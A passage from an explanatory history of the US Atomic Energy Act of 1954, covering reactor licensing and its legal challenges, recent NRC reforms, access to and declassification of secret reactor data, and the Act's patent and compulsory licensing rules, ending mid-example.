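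| Applicant | Must show citizenship, character, and financial and technical fitness | Must show the same, as the AEC requires |
| Construction | Needs a permit with earliest and latest dates | Needs a permit with earliest and latest dates |
| Operation | Licence follows if the station matches its permit and no new objection has arisen | Licence follows if the plant matches its application and the law, and nobody shows good cause against it |
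| Transfer | Needs the regulator's written consent | Needs the regulator's written consent |
| Foreign control | Restricted | Forbidden |

Norris's choice was sensible in 1954. Congress wanted private companies to use federal property under supervision, and broadcasting law offered a tested way to do it. But engineers in 1934 knew how a transmitter would behave before anyone built it, so the regulator could settle most questions when it issued the construction permit and then check that the finished station matched the permit. Most of the reactor types that companies were proposing in 1954 had never been run as large power reactors, so the AEC would have to approve construction while it was still learning whether the design was safe. A reactor also cost vastly more than a radio mast, which made it harder to refuse the owner an operating licence once it was built.

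### From application to revocation

A company had to apply in writing and under oath. It had to describe the plant, its location, and the amount and source of the fuel in enough detail for the AEC to find that operation would give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". These technical specifications became part of the licence, so a company that ran its reactor outside them violated the licence.

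Before licensing a commercial power plant, the AEC had to write to the local rate regulator and to the utilities, towns and cooperatives within transmission distance. It also had to publish a notice once a week for four weeks and then wait another four weeks.

If the AEC found the application acceptable, it gave the company a construction permit, which lapsed if the company missed the completion date without good cause. Once the company had finished the plant and updated its application, the AEC checked that the reactor matched the application and would operate within the law. The AEC then had to issue the operating licence unless someone showed good cause to refuse. A commercial licence could last up to forty years, and the AEC could renew it. The people who operated the reactor's controls also needed licences.

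Under section 189, anyone "whose interest may be affected" could demand a hearing when the AEC granted, amended, suspended or revoked a licence, and take part as a party. A party that lost could ask a federal court of appeals to review the decision. Courts still require challengers to become parties before seeking review. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against challengers to a licence for a private storage site for spent fuel in West Texas. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they could not sue because the agency had never formally admitted them as parties to its proceeding.

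Section 187 made every licence subject to later changes in the law and in the AEC's rules. The AEC could revoke a licence for a false statement in the application, a breach of its terms, or any newly discovered fact that would have justified refusing the licence. It could then take back the fuel at once. In cases of extreme importance to defence or public safety, it could enter the plant and run it before holding the usual proceedings, though it had to compensate the owner.

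### An undefined safety standard

The phrase "health and safety of the public" recurs throughout the licensing chapters, but Congress never defined it. The Act set no limit on radiation doses, no minimum distance between a reactor and a city and no acceptable risk of an accident. Applicants had to observe whatever safety standards the AEC "may by rule establish". Murphy (1986), in *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*, observes that Congress gave little guidance on when to grant a licence and left the AEC to work out its policy through regulation.

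This flexibility suited a new technology, but the AEC had to judge its first applications while it was still writing the rules. It did not adopt criteria for reactor sites until 1962, when several private plants were already running. The open wording also gave courts few standards for reviewing the AEC's decisions.

### Commercial and research licences

Section 103 of the Act covered commercial licences. Before issuing any, the AEC had to find in writing that the type of reactor was "sufficiently developed to be of practical value" for industry or commerce. This was simpler than the procedure in section 7 of the 1946 Act. The AEC then had to issue non-exclusive licences to applicants whose use of the fuel was proportionate to the amount they needed, who would meet its safety standards and who would give it the technical information it required. The AEC could use this information only for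 defence and safety, whereas the 1946 Act would have made licensees share data that might help competitors.

Commercial licences also required an antitrust review. Section 105 required the AEC to send each proposed licence to the Attorney General, who had up to ninety days to advise whether it would tend to create "a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws". The AEC had to publish this advice but did not have to follow it. Ordinary antitrust law applied to every licensee, and the AEC could revoke the licence of a company that a court found had broken it, but only the review could identify a problem before anyone built the plant. The review was one of the Act's main responses to the fear that a few former contractors would replace the federal monopoly with their own.

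Section 104 covered reactors for medical treatment and research, including reactors meant to demonstrate practical value. Congress told the AEC to regulate these as lightly as its duties allowed and to give priority to projects likely to produce major advances. The AEC could issue Section 104 licences without seeking advice from the Attorney General.

The AEC licensed every private power reactor under section 104 until 1970, because it never made a finding of practical value. This was clearly right in the 1950s, when no reactor could compete with coal. It was harder to defend after December 1963, when Jersey Central Power and Light ordered a large reactor for Oyster Creek, New Jersey, expecting it to produce cheaper electricity than a coal plant. Other utilities soon placed dozens of orders. The AEC considered making the finding but decided against it in 1965, saying it had too little operating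 experience with large plants. Its caution about costs was reasonable, since they later rose far above the forecasts. But a utility that ordered a reactor to serve its ordinary customers was not really doing research, and the AEC could postpone the finding indefinitely.

Municipal utilities and cooperatives had the most to lose from the delay. They wanted to buy shares in the new plants or buy power from them, and an antitrust review would have given them some leverage over the private companies that controlled the transmission lines. Several North Carolina towns challenged the AEC over Duke Power's Oconee reactors. In *Cities of Statesville v. AEC* (1969), a federal appeals court upheld the use of section 104 and agreed that the AEC did not have to weigh antitrust objections before issuing those licences.

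In December 1970, Congress abolished the finding of practical value and put new commercial reactors under section 103, while plants that already had research licences generally stayed under section 104. The Attorney General now had up to 180 days to give advice. The AEC had to make its own finding on competition, and it could refuse a licence or attach conditions. Under this stronger review, the AEC's successor ordered Alabama Power to offer a rural cooperative part-ownership of its Farley plant, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 1982.

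The advance review that Congress wrote into the 1954 Act did not apply to any power reactor for sixteen years. By the time it did, the leading manufacturers and utilities had established themselves. Congress ended the review for new applications in 2005.

### The breeder reactor near Detroit

The most important early test of the two-step licence came from the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities and manufacturers led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison. In January 1956 the company applied under section 104 to build a breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach, on Lake Erie about thirty miles from Detroit. The reactor would use liquid sodium as coolant and have no moderator to slow the neutrons. The AEC had little experience with such reactors, and two months earlier part of the core of the small experimental breeder in Idaho had melted during a test.

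The AEC's outside safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported in June 1956 that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The AEC kept the report private, but Commissioner Thomas Murray told members of Congress about it. In August the AEC issued the construction permit over Murray's dissent. It expected further research to answer the safety questions before the company asked to operate the plant.

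Three unions, representing car, electrical and paper workers, demanded a hearing. Many of their members lived in the area. The AEC admitted the unions as parties but let construction continue. It confirmed the permit in May 1959, and the unions went to court.

The case depended on how two sections of the Act fitted together. Section 182 required enough information to show that a reactor would adequately protect the public, but it referred to licences "to operate". Section 185 provided for a construction permit and a later operating licence, and treated the permit as a licence for all other purposes of the Act. The unions argued that the AEC therefore had to make the full safety finding before construction began. They also argued that once a company had spent a large sum on a reactor, the AEC would find it very hard to keep the plant shut.

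The federal appeals court in Washington agreed with the unions in June 1960, by two votes to one. It also held that the AEC needed compelling reasons to allow a reactor so close to a large population. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). Justice William Brennan wrote that Congress had provided for two separate decisions. The AEC needed reasonable assurance of safety before construction, but it could leave the definitive finding until the design was complete. Brennan pointed out that the Joint Committee had known of this practice and had not changed the law. He added that the company had fair warning that it was building at its own risk, and that the AEC could not consider the investment when it judged safety.

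Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, called this "a light-hearted approach" to an extremely dangerous process. He thought a nearly finished project would win approval because of its momentum.

Brennan had the better reading of the statute. Section 185 would have served much less purpose if the AEC had to settle every safety question before construction began. Douglas was probably more accurate about how agencies behave, because regulators have almost never refused to license a finished reactor. When a licensing board did refuse in January 1984, for the Byron plant in Illinois, an appeal board overturned the refusal, and the plant had its licence before the end of the year. The operating-licence review still had some effect. Regulators had halted work on the nearly complete Zimmer reactor in Ohio because of poor construction, and in January 1984 its owners gave up on nuclear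 power and converted the plant to burn coal.

The Detroit reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the melted fuel did not collapse into an explosive mass, the far worse accident that the advisers had worried about. The failure was not the disaster that the reactor's opponents had predicted. The reactor started running again in 1970 and closed in 1972, but it never became a useful source of commercial power.

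Congress addressed the secrecy in 1957, well before the courts settled the dispute over the permit. The law that set up accident insurance for reactors also gave the safety advisers a permanent legal role, made their reports on power reactors public and required a hearing on every application to build one. It did not change the two-step licence.

### One agency as promoter and regulator

Mazuzan and Walker list the AEC's three main duties under the law: developing nuclear weapons, encouraging private use of atomic energy and regulating its safety. In the Detroit case, the second duty interfered with the third. The AEC had accepted the breeder into its programme of demonstration reactors before it ruled on the safety of the site. It wanted the project to succeed, but it also had to decide whether to let it go ahead.

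Having the AEC both promote and regulate reactors had a practical defence in 1954. Nearly everyone who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors, and a separate regulator would have had no laboratories and few experts. The AEC also did not approve everything. In 1964 its regulatory staff advised against a reactor at Bodega Bay, California, because of the earthquake risk, and Pacific Gas and Electric withdrew. By then the AEC had moved its regulatory staff out from under the general manager, who ran the promotional programmes, but the same five commissioners still directed both sides.

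The defence weakened as the industry grew and independent expertise became easier to find. In 1972 the AEC held long hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor's core if its main coolant escapes, and some of the agency's own researchers testified that they doubted its rules were adequate. Critics could then cite experts inside the AEC, as well as outside opponents, who thought it had been too easily satisfied.

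Safety was only one motive for breaking up the AEC. After the oil shortages of 1973, the Nixon administration wanted a single agency for research on every kind of energy, and reactor licensing did not fit there. Chet Holifield introduced the bill in November 1973. The House passed it the following month by 355 votes to 25, and President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The Energy Research and Development Administration, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and weapons production. The NRC took over licensing in January 1975 under the licensing sections of the 1954 Act, which stayed in force.

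The split removed an obvious conflict of interest, though much of the AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC and kept the same habits and rules. It also created a new problem, because the public will blame an agency responsible only for safety if a reactor has an accident, but hardly anyone will blame it for a useful reactor that a company never builds. Supporters of nuclear power came to believe that this made the NRC too slow and cautious.

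### Licensing changes in 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump acted on that complaint in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide applications for new reactors within eighteen months. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the agency "to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power development". Congress had separated a similar duty from licensing in 1974. A regulator can work faster without lowering its standards, but deadlines and a duty to encourage nuclear power both push it towards approval, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a quick approval reflects a better process or a weaker review.

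The NRC finalised a rule on 22 October 2026 that lets companies use results from federal demonstration reactors to support commercial reactor applications, as Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*. The reactors may belong to programmes of the Department of Energy or the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. According to gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, this was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC completed under the order. The NRC expected the rule to be published in early November, and it was due to take effect thirty days later.

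Applicants must still meet all NRC requirements, and they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration and the commercial plant that could affect safety. The NRC says it will evaluate the commercial project independently. After receiving 136 public comments on its April proposal, the agency made the applicant's responsibility more explicit.

The rule could help with the problem the AEC faced near Detroit, where it had to approve construction before it had the relevant experience. A working demonstration would supply some of that experience in advance. However, the Department of Energy promotes nuclear power and oversees its own demonstrations, so the NRC will rely partly on a promoter's evidence. The rule's value will depend on how rigorously the NRC checks that evidence, especially how it treats the differences between a small test reactor and a commercial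 plant near a town.

A rule that the NRC finalised in October 2026 also changes hearings, creating standard, focused and expedited tracks for contested cases. Newsroom America reports that the simplest disputes should take around six months, and most others about a year. The NRC may also adopt a 553-page proposal from mid-2026, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes as perhaps the agency's most consequential licensing overhaul in a generation.

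The two-step licence survives, but since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for a combined licence to build and operate. A combined licence gives investors more certainty, but the applicant must settle most of the design first. Companies with new designs often prefer a construction permit for the same reason the Detroit group needed one. *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit* (Rowe, 2026) reported an approval in September for the Clinch River site in Tennessee. The NRC (2026) also announced its first permit in almost sixty years to build a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, which it counted as the year's third permit for an advanced design.

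The old hearing procedure was still in use when a Dow subsidiary applied to build four 80-megawatt gas-cooled reactors at Dow's chemical works in Seadrift, Texas. The NRC admitted a local environmental group, San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, as a party in January 2026, and a licensing board scheduled arguments for 26 February, according to Nuclear News' *NRC board to hear challenges to Dow's Long Mott application* (2026). The Texas Tribune's *Dow gets approval for four advanced nuclear reactors in Texas* (2026) reported on 12 November that the NRC had approved construction. Dow will still need permission to operate the reactors.

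### The suit over very small reactors

Texas, Utah and the reactor developer Last Energy sued the NRC on 30 December 2024, arguing that some reactors are too small and safe to need an NRC licence. Florida, Louisiana, the Arizona legislature and the developers Deep Fission and Valar Atomics had joined by the time of the State of Texas' *First Amended Complaint* (2025).

The plaintiffs base their argument on the 1954 Act's definition of a utilization facility. It covers equipment that the agency determines by rule can use nuclear material in amounts significant for defence, or in a way that affects public health and safety. In 1956 the AEC adopted a rule that treated practically every reactor as such a facility, whatever its size. The plaintiffs say this ignored the limits Congress had written. According to Utility Dive, they told the court that Last Energy's design has "no credible mode of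 radioactive release even in the worst reasonable scenario". The company said it had focused on Europe, where it had agreements for more than fifty reactor facilities, because it could find regulators there that exempt very small risks.

The NRC replied that the challenge came decades too late. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's summary of the agency's position, the time limit for such a suit is six years, and Texas has had reactors operating under the definition since at least 1957. The NRC also argued that the plaintiffs had chosen the wrong court.

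The plaintiffs have a serious point about the wording of the Act. Congress could have explicitly required a licence for every reactor, but it wrote a test of significance instead. However, it also let the agency decide which reactors meet that test, and licensing reviews exist to check claims like the plaintiffs' main factual one, that a particular design cannot release dangerous amounts of radiation. Granting an exemption based on the developer's own analysis would mean accepting that claim before the agency had checked it.

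A victory in the lawsuit against the NRC could force it to give up some of its licensing authority to the states, according to Camacho (2025), in *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors*. Many in the industry feared this would hurt them, perhaps because a company selling one standard design might face different rules in every state. The states might also gain less than they hope. Since 1959 Congress has let them take over the licensing of special nuclear material only in amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction. A reactor needs more than that, so its owner would probably still need a federal licence for the fuel.

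The two sides began settlement talks in 2025. On 30 June Judge Jeremy Kernodle suspended the case until 29 September at their joint request, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Lawsuit challenging NRC's SMR licensing paused until September* (2025). The outcome of the talks is unclear.

Last Energy has meanwhile found another way to build in Texas, outside the licensing system. The Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's power to authorise certain reactors this way, has approved the safety analysis for the company's pilot reactor at a Texas A&M University site. World Nuclear News' *Last Energy's Texas micro-modular reactor clears safety analysis* (2026) reports that only a readiness review remains before the department can authorise the reactor to start. If the reactor runs well, the company could submit the results to the NRC under the October rule when it applies for a commercial licence.

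## Access to secret reactor information

In 1954 most of what Americans knew about reactors was in secret government reports, and a licence to build a reactor was of little use to a company that could not read them. From April 1955 the AEC let approved companies read many of these reports under security rules, while its reviewers decided which reports to make public.

### Secret by subject

Congress kept the category of Restricted Data in the 1954 Act and changed its definition only slightly. The category covered "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. The energy clause applied to every power reactor. Data stayed in the category until the AEC removed it.

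Most government secrets become secret only after an official with authority to classify decides that the information affects national defence. Restricted Data needs no such decision. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of these rules, explains that officials call it "born classified" because it is secret from the moment it exists. The government need not own the information or have paid for it, so a physicist working alone at home could produce some. The Act does not contain the phrase or explicitly say that Restricted Data is classified. Officials inferred this from the definition and from the sections on declassification.

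For years the rule affected few people outside the government's programme, because almost all the relevant research took place in AEC facilities. After 1954, companies could do reactor research with their own money, and their results might also be Restricted Data.

### Why companies needed the data

To write the safety description in a licence application, a company had to know how fuel and metals behaved under radiation, how to control a chain reaction, and how to handle spent fuel. The AEC's laboratories and contractors had spent more than a decade learning these things. Without access to their results, a newcomer would have had to repeat much of the work, and its insurers and bankers would have had little information for judging the risk.

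Before the Act, companies generally saw Restricted Data only if they were doing defence work or belonged to the AEC's industrial study programme, which had grown to eighteen teams by December 1954. If Congress had legalised private reactors but the AEC had kept its files closed to other companies, only those already with access could have made much use of the law. Holifield's complaint about the contractors' head start would then have been much harder to answer.

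The Act contained no express provision for giving companies secret data for commercial purposes, though it assumed that licensees would have some. Section 145 barred the AEC from licensing a reactor until the applicant agreed in writing to keep Restricted Data from anyone the agency had not cleared. The AEC used its general administrative powers to provide access, and began issuing access permits on 20 April 1955.

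### Access permits

An access permit allowed a company or individual to see classified data on civilian uses of atomic energy. Applicants chose between a permit for Confidential data, the lower grade, and one that also covered certain categories of Secret data. North Carolina State College, which already ran a small research reactor, applied on the Atomic Energy Commission's *Application for Access Permit*, which had to be filed in triplicate.

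Before opening any files, a permit holder had to arrange secure storage, train its staff in security, and get clearances for the people who would use the data. An "L" clearance was enough for Confidential data, but Secret data required a "Q" clearance. The Civil Service Commission, which ran background checks on federal employees, investigated each person's "character, associations, and loyalty". If it found reason to doubt someone's loyalty, it passed the case to the Federal Bureau of Investigation.

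By the end of 1955 the AEC had received 686 applications and issued 602 permits, 430 of them for Confidential data only, according to the Atomic Energy Commission (1956). Utilities and their associated companies held 132 and makers of metal products 107. Permit holders also included 25 insurance organisations and 17 banks and investing companies, which had no plans to build anything but had to judge the risks of companies that did.

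The Atomic Energy Commission (1957) counted 1,327 permits in effect on 30 June 1957, including one held by a tobacco company. It also counted 20,270 active personal clearances, about fifteen for each permit. Permits ran for two years, and holders had renewed 76 of the first 85 due to expire. Growth then slowed, with 1,417 permits in effect a year later. Well over half of these covered Secret data, perhaps because so much of the Confidential material had become public.

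The AEC also had to help companies find the information they needed, because its scientists had written their reports for colleagues who already knew the subject. It published a confidential monthly journal of abstracts, held classified meetings on particular reactor designs, and opened six secret libraries around the country. By mid-1957 it had sold permit holders more than 22,000 copies of Confidential reports and 5,668 of Secret ones. Consultants hired by the AEC surveyed permit holders and found them generally satisfied, though the survey could not reach companies that had never applied for a permit.

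Some applicants wanted a lead over their competitors. The electronics company Litton applied in August 1955 so that one of its scientists could work in AEC facilities. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Clair Daniel Pitts, Jr., Appellant, v. United States of America, Appellee* (1959), Litton hoped to get advance information that would be useful to its business if the AEC later released it to industry. A permit was far easier to get than a place in the old study programme, but companies that could afford guarded filing rooms and wait for clearances still had an advantage.

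The permit system still exists in federal regulations. Applicants for Secret data must list the categories they want and explain in detail why they need each, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of those regulations.

### Declassification

Under the 1946 Act, the AEC could publish Restricted Data only if doing so would not adversely affect the common defence and security. That was a severe test, because almost any technical fact might help an enemy a little. In 1954 Congress replaced it with a test of "undue risk", which let the AEC weigh the danger of publishing against the benefits. Congress also told the agency to review its secrets continuously, and added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for spreading information.

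The Act set separate rules for data on the military use of atomic weapons. The AEC and the Department of Defense had to agree before publishing any, and the President settled disagreements. The two agencies could also jointly move such data from Restricted Data to the military's ordinary classification system, so that officers could read it without a special atomic clearance. This helped military commanders but not utilities. Officials later named the material "Formerly Restricted Data", which confused people because it was still secret.

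AEC reviewers used a guide that listed which reactor topics they could release. Britain and Canada held many of the same secrets, so the three governments met each year to keep their rules consistent. In October 1954 the Americans proposed opening large areas of reactor technology, and the new rules took effect in April 1955.

A quick survey then found more than 20,000 old reports that might qualify for release or a lower classification. The AEC could not release them in batches, because a single report might combine harmless engineering with details of plutonium production. It brought some thirty-five specialists to Oak Ridge, where they reviewed more than 2,000 reports a week. Of the first 6,000, they declassified about a third, moved another third from Secret to Confidential, and left the rest unchanged.

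The AEC issued a more generous guide in December 1956 and extended it two months later. Together, these changes declassified nearly all reactors that were neither military nor built to make weapons material. A second team reviewed 18,677 documents that had stayed secret under the old rules and released 9,076 of them. The AEC also declassified most of the chemistry of preparing reactor fuel and of extracting useful material from it afterwards. It kept secret the specific processes for fuel from military and plutonium-production reactors, and said that civilian industry would not need them.

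### Sharing with other countries

The agreements for cooperation that section 123 required could cover secret as well as public information. Section 144 allowed the AEC to give another country Restricted Data on refining uranium, developing reactors, producing special nuclear material, health and safety, and peaceful uses in general. The AEC could not share anything on how to design or make a weapon. The Department of Defense could tell allies more about weapons, including their size, weight, yield and effects, but only for purposes such as defence planning and training, and only without details that would reveal important information about the design of the nuclear parts.

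In practice the AEC shared few secrets with foreign governments. Of the twenty-two agreements in force at the end of 1955, nineteen covered only unclassified information on small research reactors. The other three, with Britain, Canada and Belgium, included Restricted Data on power reactors. By June 1957 there were thirty-six agreements, seven of which covered power reactors.

American companies could also work abroad under these arrangements. From October 1955 they needed no individual approval for unclassified work in most countries. Sharing classified information still required specific permission. Atomic Power Development Associates, a Detroit research group working on breeder reactors, obtained this permission in January 1957 to train Belgian engineers.

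Far more information reached other countries through open publication. Acting on an American proposal, the United Nations held an International Conference on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy in Geneva from 8 to 20 August 1955. Seventy-three nations took part, including the Soviet Union. Governments and UN agencies submitted 1,067 technical papers, 512 of them from the United States. The sessions covered power reactors, fuel elements and even the extraction of fissionable products from used fuel. The Americans brought a working research reactor, which they handed over to the Swiss government on the last day.

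The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began revising its guide before anyone proposed the Geneva conference, which gets much of the credit for opening up reactor technology. The AEC attributed the revision to American industry's growing interest in power reactors. The new rules then allowed American scientists to present papers at the conference that they could not have published a year earlier.

### Secrets produced without the government

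Permits and guides covered information in government files. They did not settle what should happen when a private person independently reached a secret result. The Act does not forbid reaching such a result, but it forbids passing it to people without authority to receive it. In theory, an inventor without a clearance could have no right to keep his own notes.

The AEC usually got its way by asking. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

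*The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, refused a similar request in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb functioned from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that his article contained Restricted Data regardless of where he had found the information, and in March federal judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, this is the only time the government has taken a noncompliant private party to court over Restricted Data.

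The magazine's defenders relied on the First Amendment's protection of the press. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying censorship before publication. The Pentagon Papers were the government's own documents, but Morland had written his article himself and had never promised to keep a secret. Warren replied that the Pentagon Papers were history, whereas this article might help another country build a hydrogen bomb, and that a mistaken decision to allow publication could be impossible to undo.

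In September another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing essentially the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article. No appeals court ruled on whether the government can constitutionally suppress Restricted Data that a private person has produced.

Warren was right that a bomb design is equally dangerous no matter who worked it out. But this is an argument for suppressing particular designs, and the Act covers whole subjects, including many facts that are harmless or already in libraries. The government's practice is narrower than the term "born classified" suggests, and easier to defend. Since 1998 the Department of Energy has been able to classify private work as Restricted Data only if its Secretary or Deputy Secretary personally decides to do so in writing. The Secretary first did so in June 2001, for parts of SILEX, the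 laser enrichment process that Global Laser Enrichment now plans to use at Paducah.

### Licensing compared with declassification

Licensing did more than declassification to get the first private reactors started. The Detroit group applied to build its breeder in January 1956, almost a year before the AEC declassified information on most civilian reactors. Detroit Edison had been studying secret data since 1951, and a cleared company could design a plant from classified reports. But under the old law, such a company could not have owned the plant even if every report had been public.

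Licensing could achieve little where information remained secret, as it did in uranium enrichment. In the 1960s four companies with access permits were doing their own research on enriching uranium in centrifuges, but they stopped when the AEC asked them to. Secrecy was not the only obstacle to private enrichment, but it allowed the AEC to end a company's access to the data. The government could not recall published reports, so it would have found it very hard to regain control of reactor technology once that was public.

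### Reactor knowledge and the spread of weapons

Publishing reactor technology also made it easier for other countries to build bombs. In 1946 Senator Edwin Johnson recalled physicists telling his committee that a country making plutonium in power reactors was about three-quarters of the way to a weapon. General Groves had testified that getting the uranium or plutonium was harder than building the bomb. If they were right, the AEC was releasing much of the knowledge more useful for building a bomb while guarding weapon designs. The 1954 Act relied on safeguards to stop countries from diverting civilian material, but safeguards could not restrict what those countries' engineers learned.

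Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, answered in 1965 that science "cannot for long be kept under lock and key". Other countries had their own uranium and scientists, and if the United States refused to help them, they might turn to suppliers who asked for no promise of peaceful use. These were good reasons to expect the knowledge to spread eventually, but they did not show that the United States had to speed up its spread. Adrian Fisher, an American arms-control official, said the same year that civilian programmes had made a bomb considerably cheaper for any technically capable country.

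India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and for which the United States had provided heavy water. Declassification was not solely responsible, since the material and equipment mattered as well as the published science. Still, *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* concludes that some of the data released between 1955 and 1978 helped other countries towards weapons more than officials had expected. The case against declassification is strongest for the chemistry of spent fuel, which is needed to separate plutonium but not to run a reactor.

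For decades officials believed the Act barred them from reclassifying Restricted Data once they had released it. In 1981 Congress gave the Department of Energy power to restrict some declassified information again, including material on weapons and the design of production plants. Two years later Congress limited this power to defence programmes. The department's rules exempt documents that are already widely available to the public.

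## Patents and compulsory licensing

Declassification let a company read about a reactor component, but a patent could still stop the company from using it. A patent gives an inventor the right, for a limited time, to prevent others from making, using or selling an invention. In return, the inventor must publish a description that a skilled person could follow. Owners often license their inventions to other companies for a fee called a royalty. If someone uses an invention without permission, the owner can sue for damages and ask for an injunction, a court order to stop.

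### Section 11 of the 1946 Act

The duty to publish patents was a problem in 1946, because a patent on a better way to make plutonium would have revealed the method to foreign governments. During the war, Captain Robert Lavender, a government patent adviser, had filed secret applications covering the bomb itself so that nobody outside the project could claim it first. He told senators that the Patent Office kept them in separate safes. Some critics of the 1946 bill wanted a permanent class of secret patents. James Newman and Miller, in *Patents and Atomic Energy*, thought this absurd, since the owners of such patents would eventually have to argue over them in court. Newman had been counsel to the Senate committee that wrote the Act.

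In section 11 the U.S. Congress made the rules depend on what an invention was for:

- Inventors could get no patent on anything useful solely for making fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and Congress revoked the patents that already existed.
- If an invention had other uses too, the patent covered only those. The maker of a patented vacuum pump could enforce its rights against an ordinary factory, but not against a plant separating uranium isotopes.
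- Patent owners could not enforce their rights against nuclear research.
- Inventions for other atomic uses, such as power, could have patents. But the AEC had a duty to declare a patent "affected with the public interest" if the invention used atomic energy or was essential to using it, and if licensing it was necessary to the Act's purposes. Any company with a section 7 licence could then use the invention for a reasonable royalty.

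People who lost existing patent rights could claim compensation, and others who reported useful inventions could ask for an award. A Patent Compensation Board of at least two AEC employees considered the claims.

The last rule never helped a power company, because the AEC had not made the report that section 7 licences depended on. It also did not cover medicine, because doctors needed no section 7 licence. The inventor of an atomic device for treating cancer could therefore charge whatever patients would pay. Newman and Miller attributed the omission to a drafting mistake.

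Section 11 was controversial from the start. A former assistant commissioner of patents told a House committee that it was copied from the Soviet constitution. At one point the House replaced it with provisions that made no allowance for secrecy. According to the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, Senator Eugene Millikin, a conservative Republican, spoke for ninety minutes in the conference committee to defend the Senate's text, which survived.

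### The patent dispute in 1954

Patents were one way the AEC's former contractors could turn their head start into a private monopoly. The next useful improvement would probably come from one of them, and ordinary patent law would let that contractor keep everyone else from using it.

Eisenhower proposed keeping compulsory licensing "for a limited period". A compulsory licence is an order that lets someone use a patented invention without the owner's consent, in return for a royalty. According to *Incentives & Awards*, part of a 1976 patent report by the Energy Research and Development Administration, he hoped that enough companies would enter the field within five years to make the rule unnecessary. Strauss also wanted a transition, but the Joint Committee's first draft would have restored ordinary patents at once for everything except weapons.

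Some companies and legislators saw compulsory licensing as an attack on the patent system. Corry's *Compulsory Licensing of Patents* (1958) traced similar disputes to the early twentieth century. At hearings in 1912, opponents said that compulsory licences would burden small companies with lawsuits, encourage inventors to keep their work secret, and take away the exclusive right a patent promised. Congress had since considered many compulsory licensing bills and passed very few. Britain, however, had allowed compulsory licences since 1883.

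Members who favoured public power wanted stronger rules than Eisenhower did, for the same reason they objected to a "giveaway" of public investment. Chet Holifield later said the purpose was to let all of American industry use technology developed with tax money, and to prevent a monopoly in any part of the reactor business.

The argument for exclusive rights is strongest when an inventor has taken the risk. But by 1954 the government had paid for most of the research, and secrecy had kept potential competitors away from it. These conditions were unlikely to last, so it made sense for compulsory licensing to be temporary.

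The bill that the Joint Committee sent to Congress included compulsory licensing for patents whose owners applied before 1 September 1959. The House removed this five-year rule and the Senate kept it. The conference committee's second report, which became law, included it. In March 1957, Sterling Cole introduced a bill to repeal the rule, but the bill died without a hearing.

### The 1954 patent chapter

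Sections 151 to 160 of the new Act replaced section 11 of the 1946 Act. Congress kept the ban on patents for inventions useful solely in atomic weapons, but dropped it for methods of making plutonium and enriched uranium and ended the exemption for research. Inventors had ninety days to report an atomic invention to the AEC unless they had applied for a patent, in which case the Patent Office told the AEC. People whose applications had failed under the 1946 rules had a year to revive them.

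Section 152 treated any atomic invention made under a contract or "other relationship" with the AEC as the agency's own, even if the agency had spent nothing on it. Every applicant for an atomic patent had to state under oath how the invention came about. The AEC then had ninety days to claim the patent, and an inventor who disagreed could go to a Patent Office board and then to court. The AEC could also waive its claim, and it sometimes left a contractor with exclusive rights in a non-atomic field where the contractor already did business.

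Section 155 also protected newcomers by barring patents on inventions that the atomic programme had already known or used in secret. This meant nobody could patent an old idea they had found in a classified report.

Section 153 let the AEC grant compulsory licences by two routes. After giving the owner a chance to be heard, it could declare a patent affected with the public interest and then license companies that needed the invention. A company could also apply for a licence under a particular patent without a declaration. Both routes were narrower than the 1946 rule. The AEC no longer had a duty to make such declarations, the invention had to be "of primary importance", and each company had to prove its own need. But more kinds of company were eligible, including those with licences for medical uses or for radioactive byproducts.

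Federal agencies could already use any patented invention under another law, which left the owner to sue for payment, so Congress did not write section 153 for the government's benefit.

Under Section 158, if a court found that the owner of an atomic patent had intentionally used it to break the antitrust laws, the court could order the owner to license the patent to any AEC licensee who showed a need. This power had no expiry date.

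### A newcomer's application

Suppose a manufacturer with AEC contracts invents a better fuel element, applies for a patent in 1957 and receives it in 1960. A utility planning its first reactor wants to buy elements of this design from a different supplier.

The utility would first find out who owned the patent. If the manufacturer had made the invention under its AEC contract, the AEC would normally own the patent and license it to the utility free of charge. The manufacturer might instead have developed the element with its own money, outside any contract, and refused to license it.

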